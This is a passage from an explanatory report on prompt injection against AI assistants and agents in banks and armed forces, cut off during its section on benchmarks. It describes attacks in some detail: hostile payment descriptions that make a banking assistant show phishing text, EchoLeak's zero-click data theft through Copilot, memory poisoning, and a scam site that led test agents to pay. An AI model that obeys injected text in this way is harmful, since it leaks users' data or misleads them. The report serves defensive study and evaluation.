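# Prompt injection and security controls for language models in defence and finance

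## Language models in banks and armed forces, and why text can redirect them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the people who run or use the system. The attacker does not need to break into the system, which can pick up the text from an email, a web page or the reference line on a payment during ordinary work. Banks and armed forces have more reason than most to guard against this, since both hold data and powers that outsiders would like to exploit, and both now use language models to process large volumes of text written by outsiders.

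### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next in any text. It answers a question by producing one token, adding it to the text so far and predicting again until the answer is complete.

A model's context window is all the text it has before it at a given moment. The window usually holds much more than the user's question. The operator, the organisation that runs the application, puts a system prompt at the top, which contains standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits. Users normally cannot see it. Many applications also use retrieval, in which search software finds relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the window so that the model can use material outside its training data.

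On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that other software reads and carries out, for example by running a search or sending a payment. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out such actions, often many in a row. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request, retrieves documents if it has a store to search, reasons about its next step if its design includes that, and writes a tool call. Software executes the call, the result goes back into the context window, and the loop begins again.

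The security problem starts when the tool's result returns to the model. Conventional programs keep different kinds of data in separate inputs, but an agent holds the operator's rules, the user's request and the tool's result in one running text, divided only by labels and separators. Agents therefore inherit the weaknesses of their underlying model, including prompt injection, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns, and they can also act on a mistake.

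A bank customer might ask the assistant in a banking app for an overview of recent transactions. The software fetches the records and places them in the context window, and the model summarizes them. Each record has a description field, which the sender fills in for incoming payments. Anyone who can send the customer money can therefore put text into the model's context window. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) showed this with a two-cent transfer in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*.

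A staff officer's assistant works in much the same way. The officer asks for a one-page summary of the night's reports, the software retrieves them, and the model condenses them. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (Yorkman and Reith, 2025), a survey from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, lists synthesising intelligence reports among the main military uses and mentions a US Pacific Air Forces team that demonstrated report summaries at a hackathon. If one of the reports reproduces a web page or a stranger's message, an adversary may have written part of the context window.

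Both examples contain untrusted text, which here means any text in the model's input that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside published examples in which text given to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for translation made the model ignore the task and print a phrase the writer had chosen. A day later, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to text from strangers.

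In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the system, as when a customer persuades a bank's service chatbot to break its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a payment reference, and never uses the system. The legitimate user is often the victim. Both summarising assistants described above face mainly indirect injection.

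Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definition, which reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself, for example to extract instructions that its maker trained it to withhold. Prompt injection, in Willison's sense, targets an application, and only one that joins trusted text to untrusted text. A successful jailbreak makes the model write text it should not, but an injection can let the attacker use another person's access.

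Sources define prompt injection differently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines injection as the work of a third party, which excludes the direct form. A buyer has to ask which definition a supplier's tests used, because results can differ by type of attack. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), found a low failure rate for attacks typed into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A bank could therefore learn little about the security of its transaction summariser from the chat figure.

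### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers had learned to prevent. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, thinks the analogy has become dangerous. David C, its technical director for platforms research, made the case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

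SQL is a language programs use to send requests to a database. Suppose a web page asks for a username and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL request. An attacker who types SQL instead of a name can add a command to the request, and the database will execute what should have been data as an instruction, even if it deletes the table of users.

Parameterised queries ended this attack. The program sends the request with a placeholder where the name belongs, so the database settles the structure of the command before any name arrives. The name then comes separately, as a value, and cannot alter the command whatever the visitor types. The defence does not depend on recognising malicious usernames. It works because, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) observes, SQL has a formal grammar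 that lets the software parsing a request tell code from data; natural language has no such grammar.

A language model also has no component that could do the parser's job. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". The operator's rules and a stranger's email both arrive as tokens, and both feed the same prediction. An engineer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data, but the markers and the warning are also tokens. They help but do not create a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also notes. David C regards most current research, whether it trains models to favour real instructions or tries to detect fake ones, as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it.

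In 2022, Willison hoped for a model that would take instructions through one input and data through another. One GPT-3 variant already had separate fields like these, but injection through the data field still worked. Within days, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-input solution would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

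David C instead compares language models to a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by having it check whose authority lies behind each request, but a language model cannot reliably tell whose authority lies behind a sentence. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the context window has direct access to every tool the model can call. Designers should limit those tools with ordinary software that injected text cannot override. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. If the remaining security risk is too great for the system, the task may not suit a language model.

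The NCSC has maintained this position for agents. In guidance from May 2026, it said that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In interim advice in August, it told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance was still in preparation.

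David C argues from how models work and says only that injection "may never" be fully mitigated. A stronger claim came in June 2026 from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. The lowest error rate that any observer can reach is

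$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best observer still errs 1% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. From this, and from the fact that untrusted text feeds the same computation that decides whether to call a tool, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

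Instructions and data are certain to overlap in raw embeddings because they share everyday words. For the deeper representations, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it, and a sceptic would question that assumption. The theorem also does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover systems in which a separate policy engine, outside the model, decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

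### The case that the risk can be small enough

Optimists mostly concede that prompt injection can't be fully prevented. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Optimists argue that perfect prevention is the wrong standard, since organisations have always relied on people whom a good liar can fool.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service clerk who can grant refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the clerk. The employer still allows refunds, but trains the clerk, caps refunds through software the clerk cannot override, and flags suspicious messages. Developers can likewise identify where outside text can enter an agent and which actions become dangerous if it does, then put a control between them. ChatGPT, for example, has a check for cases where information from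 a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee, but says that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

Training has also reduced attackers' success rates. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described a test built from 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, attackers succeeded in 11 when the model had extended thinking on but no added safeguards, and in none once Anthropic added its strongest safeguards. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s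 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concluded from these results that prevention remains impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

How far this reassures a bank depends on the number of attempts. A fraudster has to fool clerks one at a time, whereas a text that works on one copy of a model may well work on every copy. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. If the 0.2% rate carried over to live systems, which nobody can assume, an attack sent with small payments to a thousand customers would succeed about twice. Anthropic replies, fairly, that real attackers usually cannot practise on the target system and that repeated attempts are more likely to be detected.

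Controls on actions also leave a gap for both summarising assistants. Software can enforce a cap on refunds because it can intercept each refund. A successful injection into a summarising assistant, however, may change only the text of the summary, so there is no tool call to block. The officer might then read a summary that omits a report, or the customer might read a false warning about the account.

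OpenAI and the NCSC largely agree on design, as both want limits that hold even after a prompt injection succeeds. They disagree about how to handle the remaining risk. OpenAI is prepared to manage it through training and rapid countermeasures, while the NCSC would have some organisations decide against the use case.

### What each sector has to protect

Security specialists divide what a system must protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that data reaches only those entitled to it, integrity means that nobody alters data or actions without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 aimed at integrity, four at confidentiality and two at availability. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and are weak evidence of what criminals or foreign services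 prefer.

For a bank, confidentiality covers customers' accounts and identities and the bank's own trading positions. Integrity covers where the money goes and what the assistant tells customers, who have good reason to trust a message in the bank's own app. Availability means payments and service keep running. The same three concerns apply to armed forces. Yorkman and Reith name classified research, intelligence and service members' personal data as the secrets at stake, and warn that manipulated prompts could produce convincing but false intelligence reports and operational plans. They add that defence systems must respond in real time, so a slow safeguard is itself a problem.

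This is one reason both sectors demand reliability as well as security. An assistant that refuses half its legitimate tasks may be safe from injection but still useless to a payments team or a military headquarters. A summary that omits a crucial report does the same damage whether an adversary planted an instruction or the model made a mistake.

Both sectors also need records, and injection makes ordinary access logs less informative. The attacker does not need to break in, because the attack misuses access that the system already has, as FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* explains to US brokerage firms. An access log will show an authorised agent using an authorised tool. To learn why the agent did so, a reviewer needs the text that was in the context window at the time. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly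 including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and to watch for failed calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining the attack. A bank can use such a record to explain a disputed payment, and a commander can use it to find out which reports an assessment relied on. The log will also contain any account details or classified passages that went through the model, so it needs protection too.

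## How hostile text enters a workflow and what harm follows

An indirect injection begins when an outsider writes text in a place that the organisation's software will later read. The system retrieves that text, usually while answering an ordinary request, and the model acts on it. The harm can then come through the answer the user reads, a link that sends data out, a tool call, or stored memory, which can bring the text into a later conversation.

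The attacker writes the text but cannot choose when the system will read it or what else will be in the context window. They can still make some safe guesses, since most bank customers will eventually ask about recent payments. Defenders can intervene at any point after the text is written. Hostile text does nothing if the model ignores it, and a model that obeys it can do less damage if it cannot access private data or send anything out.

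### A two-cent transfer at bunq

In a demonstration that Vissers and Van hamme published in April 2026, the attacker only had to send €0.02 to a customer of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, with hostile text in the payment's description field. When the customer later asked the banking app's assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the attacker's payment, and the model followed the instructions in the description. Its reply contained a phishing message that appeared to come from the bank and asked the customer to log in again.

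This message appeared inside the bank's own app, came from the bank's own assistant, and could cite the customer's real transactions, whereas an ordinary phishing email comes from outside and seldom contains anything private. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone. The assistant did not need the power to move money either, because the harm came through its answer, and a customer who believed that answer would have acted on it.

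Bunq already had filters in place. In Blue41's tests, a detector flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but a more carefully written injection was hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme attribute the miss to the fact that such a filter checks a payment description on its own, whereas the danger arises only when the assistant retrieves the description and combines it with the customer's question to write a reply.

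Blue41 and bunq discussed several fixes. The bank could pass fewer outsider-written fields to the model, separate data from instructions more clearly, restrict the links that an answer may contain, and monitor the assistant for unusual output. The two companies then checked that the measures bunq put in place had fixed the vulnerability. The simplest of these ideas is to withhold the description field. A bank can do this for most requests, such as a question about last month's total spending, but not for all of them, because the assistant needs the field when a customer asks what a particular payment was for.

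The whole account comes from Blue41, the security company that found the flaw and helped repair it, and which has a commercial interest in both the threat and the fix. It describes a controlled demonstration, with no theft from a real customer. It is good evidence that a stranger's payment could steer a real bank's assistant, but it gives little indication of how often the attack would have worked across the bank's customers, or how many of them would have believed the message.

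A laboratory test at Forcepoint, another security company, produced harm through the same exit. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, then fed ordinary and hostile emails to a single summariser. The hostile email altered the output every time. The summariser had no defences, so the result does not show how often the attack would succeed against commercial products, but the set-up is close to that of the staff officer's assistant.

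### EchoLeak: data leaving an office system

Banks and military headquarters keep much of their business in email and shared files, and AI office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can search all of it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. They named it EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

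The attacker sent an employee an email containing only text, with no attachment or malware, so an ordinary mail filter was unlikely to stop it. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about their work. Copilot searched the mailbox and files for relevant material and brought the attacker's email into the context window along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions in the email, picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address in its answer. When the employee's application displayed the answer, it requested that address automatically, without the employee clicking anything, and so sent the details to the attacker's server.

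Several controls had to fail for this to work. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections in incoming text let the email through. Another control, which removed outside links from Copilot's answers, missed this one. A browser rule limited the addresses that the application could contact, but the request travelled through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed. Each control made sense by itself, but none checked whether content from an outsider's email should have any influence over what happened to internal files.

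The injected text also stopped Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image. An investigator who began with the answer would have had nothing to connect it to the sender unless the organisation had also recorded which items Copilot retrieved.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, though both entries say that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the research became public on 11 June, and reported no known attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production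 system. That wording is a little strong, because only researchers used the flaw, as far as anyone has reported. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, treats it as an extension of an attack already seen in about a dozen products. In the basic version, the data left when the user clicked a link, a step that EchoLeak removed.

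According to Willison, data theft becomes possible when one system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three, and removing any one of them would have stopped the leak. These conditions can serve as a test for the risk of theft, but they do not cover attacks like the bunq demonstration, which needed no hidden channel to the attacker. Even if a bank closed every outgoing route from its assistant, the assistant could still show customers a false security notice.

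Removing one of the three also has a drawback. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. This restores a boundary between outsiders' text and internal files, but Copilot may then overlook relevant messages. That matters for a bank's supplier desk or a military contracts office, where most of the work involves messages from outside.

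A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, an OpenAI service that compiles reports, when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. A hostile email caused the service to search the inbox for sensitive information and send it to an address the attacker controlled. Unlike in EchoLeak, where the user's own application began the request, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network, browsers and devices could have missed it. The researchers reported success in all their repeated controlled tests.

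### Poisoned memory

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations on matters such as a user's preferred style, current projects and standing instructions. Memory poisoning occurs when an outsider's text becomes one of these notes. In later conversations, the model treats that text as the user's preference, even though the hostile document or web page is no longer in the context window.

In a hypothetical scenario that Microsoft (2026) published in June, a user opens a shared document that contains hostile text. The assistant processes the document and nothing visible happens. Days later, during an unrelated conversation, the text causes the assistant to write the attacker's content into its memory, and from then on the attacker receives changes to the user's schedule. Microsoft based the scenario on cases that three outside researchers, Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror,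 had reported to it.

The delay makes the attack harder to notice and investigate. A reviewer who examined the conversation in which the schedule first leaked would find no hostile document. They would need to know when the memory changed and which earlier text prompted the change. Copilot now records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs. Microsoft says it aims to trace the full path from the source text to the note to the note's later influence.

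Companies already use the technique for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its researchers had examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The companies put buttons on their websites that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking a button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Every case involved a real business, and the industries included finance, health and legal services. One attempt promoted a financial blog as a source on cryptocurrency.

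Microsoft did not count how many of these attempts changed a memory. Results differed between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could not reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. This could still affect a bank. An analyst whose assistant had stored such a note might receive slanted research on a supplier or an investment, and a check of that day's sources would find nothing wrong with them. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust unchecked comments posted there.

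### What researchers have found in the wild

Most of the cases above are demonstrations. Evidence of real attempts comes mainly from the open web, where anyone can search for suspicious text, and much less from inside banks and armed forces, which seldom publish their incidents.

In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, a report on injections it had seen on live websites. One of them, which Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* later singled out as an example, was text on a scam page meant to persuade an automated advertising reviewer to approve the page. Banks also use checking systems, to screen documents and customers.

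Forcepoint followed in April with Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten injections on public websites. Two were meant to obtain money, one through a $5,000 payment and the other through a donation. One was meant to obtain a secret access key, one to have files deleted, and one to send an agent to a website's administration page. Two were meant to make the model refuse to answer, and two to promote the site or its owner. The last altered the model's output, possibly, Sewani thinks, to find vulnerable systems.

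The ten examples support a more modest conclusion than Sewani's claim that attackers are actively weaponising the technique, because the report identifies no system that obeyed any of them and no victim who lost money. One injection that Sewani classes as denial of service also asks for a poem, and another carries a label suggesting that its author meant it as a joke, though Sewani reads the label as cover. The payment request is more serious, since it specifies an amount and a destination and makes sense only if aimed at an agent that can pay. Sewani also notes that the impact depends on the system's privileges, so a page that spoils a summary in one system could trigger a payment in another.

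According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google published its own findings in the same week, drawn from a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month. Google focused on blogs, forums and comment sections and excluded social media.

The fullest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 known injection phrases and variants, and reviewed the matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two specialised search services supplied about 3,300 more.

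Few of these injections appear to be attempts at theft. Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for 2%. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections tried to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 tried to detect AI visitors and about 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. An injection meant only to keep AI crawlers away could still affect a bank's research assistant in a similar way to a fraudster's, by making it refuse the task or return nonsense.

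Khodayari and colleagues also measured whether models obeyed injected instructions. In 5,200 trials, 13 models were each asked to summarise a page. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Stripping a page down to plain text before giving it to a model is common and convenient, but these results suggest it removes cues that help the model tell an instruction from the article around it.

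Both Forcepoint and Khodayari's team found their examples by searching for familiar phrases. The text that slipped past bunq's filters contained no such phrase and looked like ordinary transaction data. Counts based on such searches therefore include many injections that nobody intended as an attack on a business, and they probably miss careful ones, which a bank or an intelligence service has more reason to fear. The counts show that people are planting such text, but not how many serious attackers are doing so.

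### A payment scam aimed at agents

A well-documented case from July 2026 was more clearly criminal. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The attacker had pushed the site up the search rankings so that an agent looking for help with a coding error would find it. The page presented a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency, as the way to fix the error. Human visitors saw the same offer, so the site could also trick a careless developer. Zscaler found ten code repositories by the same attacker that led to similar sites.

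Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 different models in a sealed test environment with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Zscaler had deliberately removed all spending limits, so the test measured only the models' judgement. A rule in ordinary software that required approval for a new payee would have stopped all four payments.

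No one has shown that the scam took money from a real agent. The cryptocurrency account on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the account in earlier frauds.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and carried text presenting itself as the official address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was given the page among other web sources that did not include the real site. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given the fake page alone. When the real site was available for comparison, no model accepted the fake. A payments team should therefore give an agent the verified address of a bank or supplier from the organisation's own records, rather than have the agent work it out from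 search results.

Criminals are also building injection tools for others to use. Proofpoint, a security company that monitors underground forums, reported in July that sellers were offering tools to generate injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in a victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read it. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that one of the PDF techniques would work as its sellers intend. It also reports that attackers have not yet shifted their daily operations towards AI systems and guesses, plausibly, that this is because deceiving people still pays well enough.

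An agent can be hijacked without any hostile text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups four demonstrations from July under a single flaw, but one of them, by Manifold Security, was not an injection. Another extension in the user's browser could start any of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, because the assistant did not check that a person had clicked. The assistant could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. The result resembles EchoLeak, in that privileged software acts on an outsider's behalf, but the cause is an ordinary programming error, and programmers know how to check for a genuine click.

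### Entry points in finance and defence

A bank or a military headquarters can find its entry points by asking who could have written each field or document the model reads. The published evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from commercial systems. "Inferred" in the table means the case is based on attacks against similar material elsewhere.

| Entry point | Who could write there | State of the evidence |
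|---|---|---|
| Payment references | Anyone who can send the customer money | Demonstrated on bunq's assistant |
| Invoices | Suppliers, or someone posing as one | Inferred from attacks by email and from PDF tools on sale |
| Market news | Publishers, companies, commenters | Inferred from injections on live websites |
| Messages between trading agents | The other party, or whoever controls its agent | Largely inferred from attacks on single agents |
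| Open-source intelligence | Any author of a public page, including an adversary | Inferred from injections on live websites |
| Shared repositories | Anyone with permission to add or edit a file | Inferred from reported cases involving shared documents |
| Contractor email | The contractor, or someone who has taken over the account | Demonstrated on a commercial office system; inferred for military ones |

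In finance, the evidence for prompt injection is strongest for payment references. Vissers and Van hamme list other fields with the same weakness, including merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and staff notes on customers. Few banks designed these fields expecting that a machine might one day follow instructions written in them.

Unlike a payment reference, an invoice is often read by a system built to prepare payments, so a successful injection would occur close to a tool that moves money. Businesses also have long experience of forged invoices and usually match invoices against purchase orders before paying. That check would still catch an altered amount if ordinary software performs it, but might not if the same model both reads the invoice and does the matching.

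Hostile text in market news could cause harm even if the model makes no tool calls. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that banks often feed one system's output into another, which may then block a transaction, approve a loan or rebalance a portfolio with little human attention. A model that only grades headlines as good or bad for a share price would look harmless judging by its permissions. But if a trading program acts on those grades, anyone who can influence them can also influence its trades. Zeng and colleagues explain that firm evidence is scarce because attacks on such workflows change faster than peer review can follow, and because financial firms keep their data and systems private.

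Messages between trading agents pose the problem more directly, because each agent must read and respond to its counterparty's text. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the security of agents that negotiate and pay on their own. They trace twelve paths by which a failure in one part of such a system causes harm in another, for example when an injection into the model's reasoning leads to an unauthorised transfer. They found little direct evidence for three of these paths and label them more speculative. Some new payment schemes add another agent that judges whether the goods or services meet the agreed terms before releasing the money, and Mao and colleagues warn that this agent becomes a target too.

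The sums are still small by a bank's standards. According to one proposed standard, agents on a single platform have paid each other over $3 million without escrow or verification. Mao and colleagues note that this figure is unaudited. Much of this activity takes place on blockchains, where payments are hard to reverse. Customers' own agents, acting inside ordinary bank accounts, would raise the same questions in conventional banking.

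The defence entries rely more on inference because none of the demonstrations described above took place on a military system. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such tests secret, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

Open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media, exposes a model to the same web that Forcepoint and Khodayari's team examined. The finding that site operators planted most of the injections matters more here than for a bank. An intelligence analyst may be reading a site because an adversary runs it, in which case the adversary controls the whole page, including the parts that human readers don't see.

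An attack through contractor email would closely resemble EchoLeak, which needed only a message from outside and an employee who used the assistant normally. Staff may also be less suspicious of a defence contractor's message than a stranger's, because they expect it. In shared document and code repositories, harm can come long after the hostile text is written. A contributor can add a file months before an assistant retrieves it, and by then the person who approved the contribution may have moved to another post.

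Hostile text can reach a classified network with no internet connection if staff copy a web page or an email onto it. An EchoLeak-style request to an outside server would fail there, so the remaining danger is to integrity, for instance an assessment that gives one source too much weight.

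## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The bunq and EchoLeak attacks each needed to work only once to show that such an attack was possible. A bank deciding whether to deploy an assistant also needs to know how often attacks succeed, and how much ordinary work the assistant still gets right during an attack. Researchers estimate both by running an agent through tasks in a simulated workplace, with and without hostile text, and counting the outcomes.

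### Attack success and utility

Tests of agents usually report up to three fractions. Later papers still follow the definitions in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a bank tests a payments assistant on 20 ordinary tasks, then pairs each task with five attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. This makes 100 attack cases.

Utility without attack is the share of tasks that the assistant completes when nobody interferes. If it completes 18 of the 20:

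$$\text{utility without attack} = \frac{18}{20} = 90\%$$

Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the assistant completes the user's task correctly and does nothing harmful on the side. If it manages this in 70 cases:

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{70}{100} = 70\%$$

The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal comes about. If that happens in 12 cases:

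$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{12}{100} = 12\%$$

The last two figures do not add up to 100%, because in the other 18 cases both the attacker and the assistant failed. The assistant fails a tenth of its tasks even without an attack, which would account for about ten of these. In the rest, the hostile text probably disrupted the task but did not achieve the attacker's goal, and a payments team would still experience that as lost service. Quoting the attack success rate alone makes little sense, because an assistant that refuses every request would get the best possible result, a rate of zero.

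### AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo is a public test environment from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates office work, team messaging, travel booking and online banking. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. In the banking part, the agent has 11 tools for jobs such as making payments and summarising statements. Each of the 16 banking tasks is paired with nine attacker goals, which makes 144 attack cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. One attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

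The hostile text appears where an outsider could realistically have written it. Debenedetti and colleagues left placeholders in the simulated data, in places such as the body of an email or the contents of a file, and the test software fills them with text designed to achieve the attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the surrounding content looks ordinary. For the bill-paying task, the bill is an obvious candidate, because someone other than the user wrote it.

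AgentDojo scores each run with ordinary code that examines the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after. If the attacker wanted a transfer, for example, the code checks whether it was made. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo can also give the agent each attacker goal as if the user had requested it. This tests whether the agent can perform the action at all, since a weak model can appear to resist an attack when it tried to carry it out and failed.

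The 2024 results are now out of date. At the time, every model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones could not complete the attacker's task even when they began it.

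More recent AgentDojo figures come from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which measured attack success rates of 7.59% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.97% for Qwen3-8B, two small open models. After extra training, both rates fell to about 1%. Comparing these rates with the 2024 figures does not show that small models now resist attacks better than the 2024 leaders, because the set of attack cases has grown to 949 and small models may still be failing at the attacker's tasks for lack of skill.

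A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate but be useless in practice. An earlier survey by Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks put all the information the agent needs into the user's request. Real agents often have to take direction from material they find, for example by following a configuration file or choosing a step based on a document's contents. A defence that makes the agent ignore such material does well on most benchmarks, but in a bank it could leave the agent unable to follow the payment terms on a supplier's invoice.

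### FinVault and work inside a financial firm

AgentDojo's banking tasks are those of a customer with an online account. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work for the financial firm, with tasks such as reviewing cross-border transfers and deciding on personal loans. It drew its 31 scenarios from regulatory cases in lending, insurance, securities, payments, anti-money-laundering compliance and risk management.

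Each FinVault scenario has a working database that the agent can change through its tools, along with permission checks, compliance rules and a log. The test software determines whether an attack succeeded from the agent's tool calls and any changes to the records. It can therefore detect whether the agent approved an improper loan, while earlier financial tests mostly checked whether a model would write something improper.

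Yang and colleagues built 107 weaknesses into the scenarios. Most would lead to a breach of regulations or a fraudulent approval, and 7% would hide a violation from the firm's own logs or monitoring. They applied eight attack techniques to each weakness, for a total of 856 attacks, and used 107 legitimate cases to measure false alarms.

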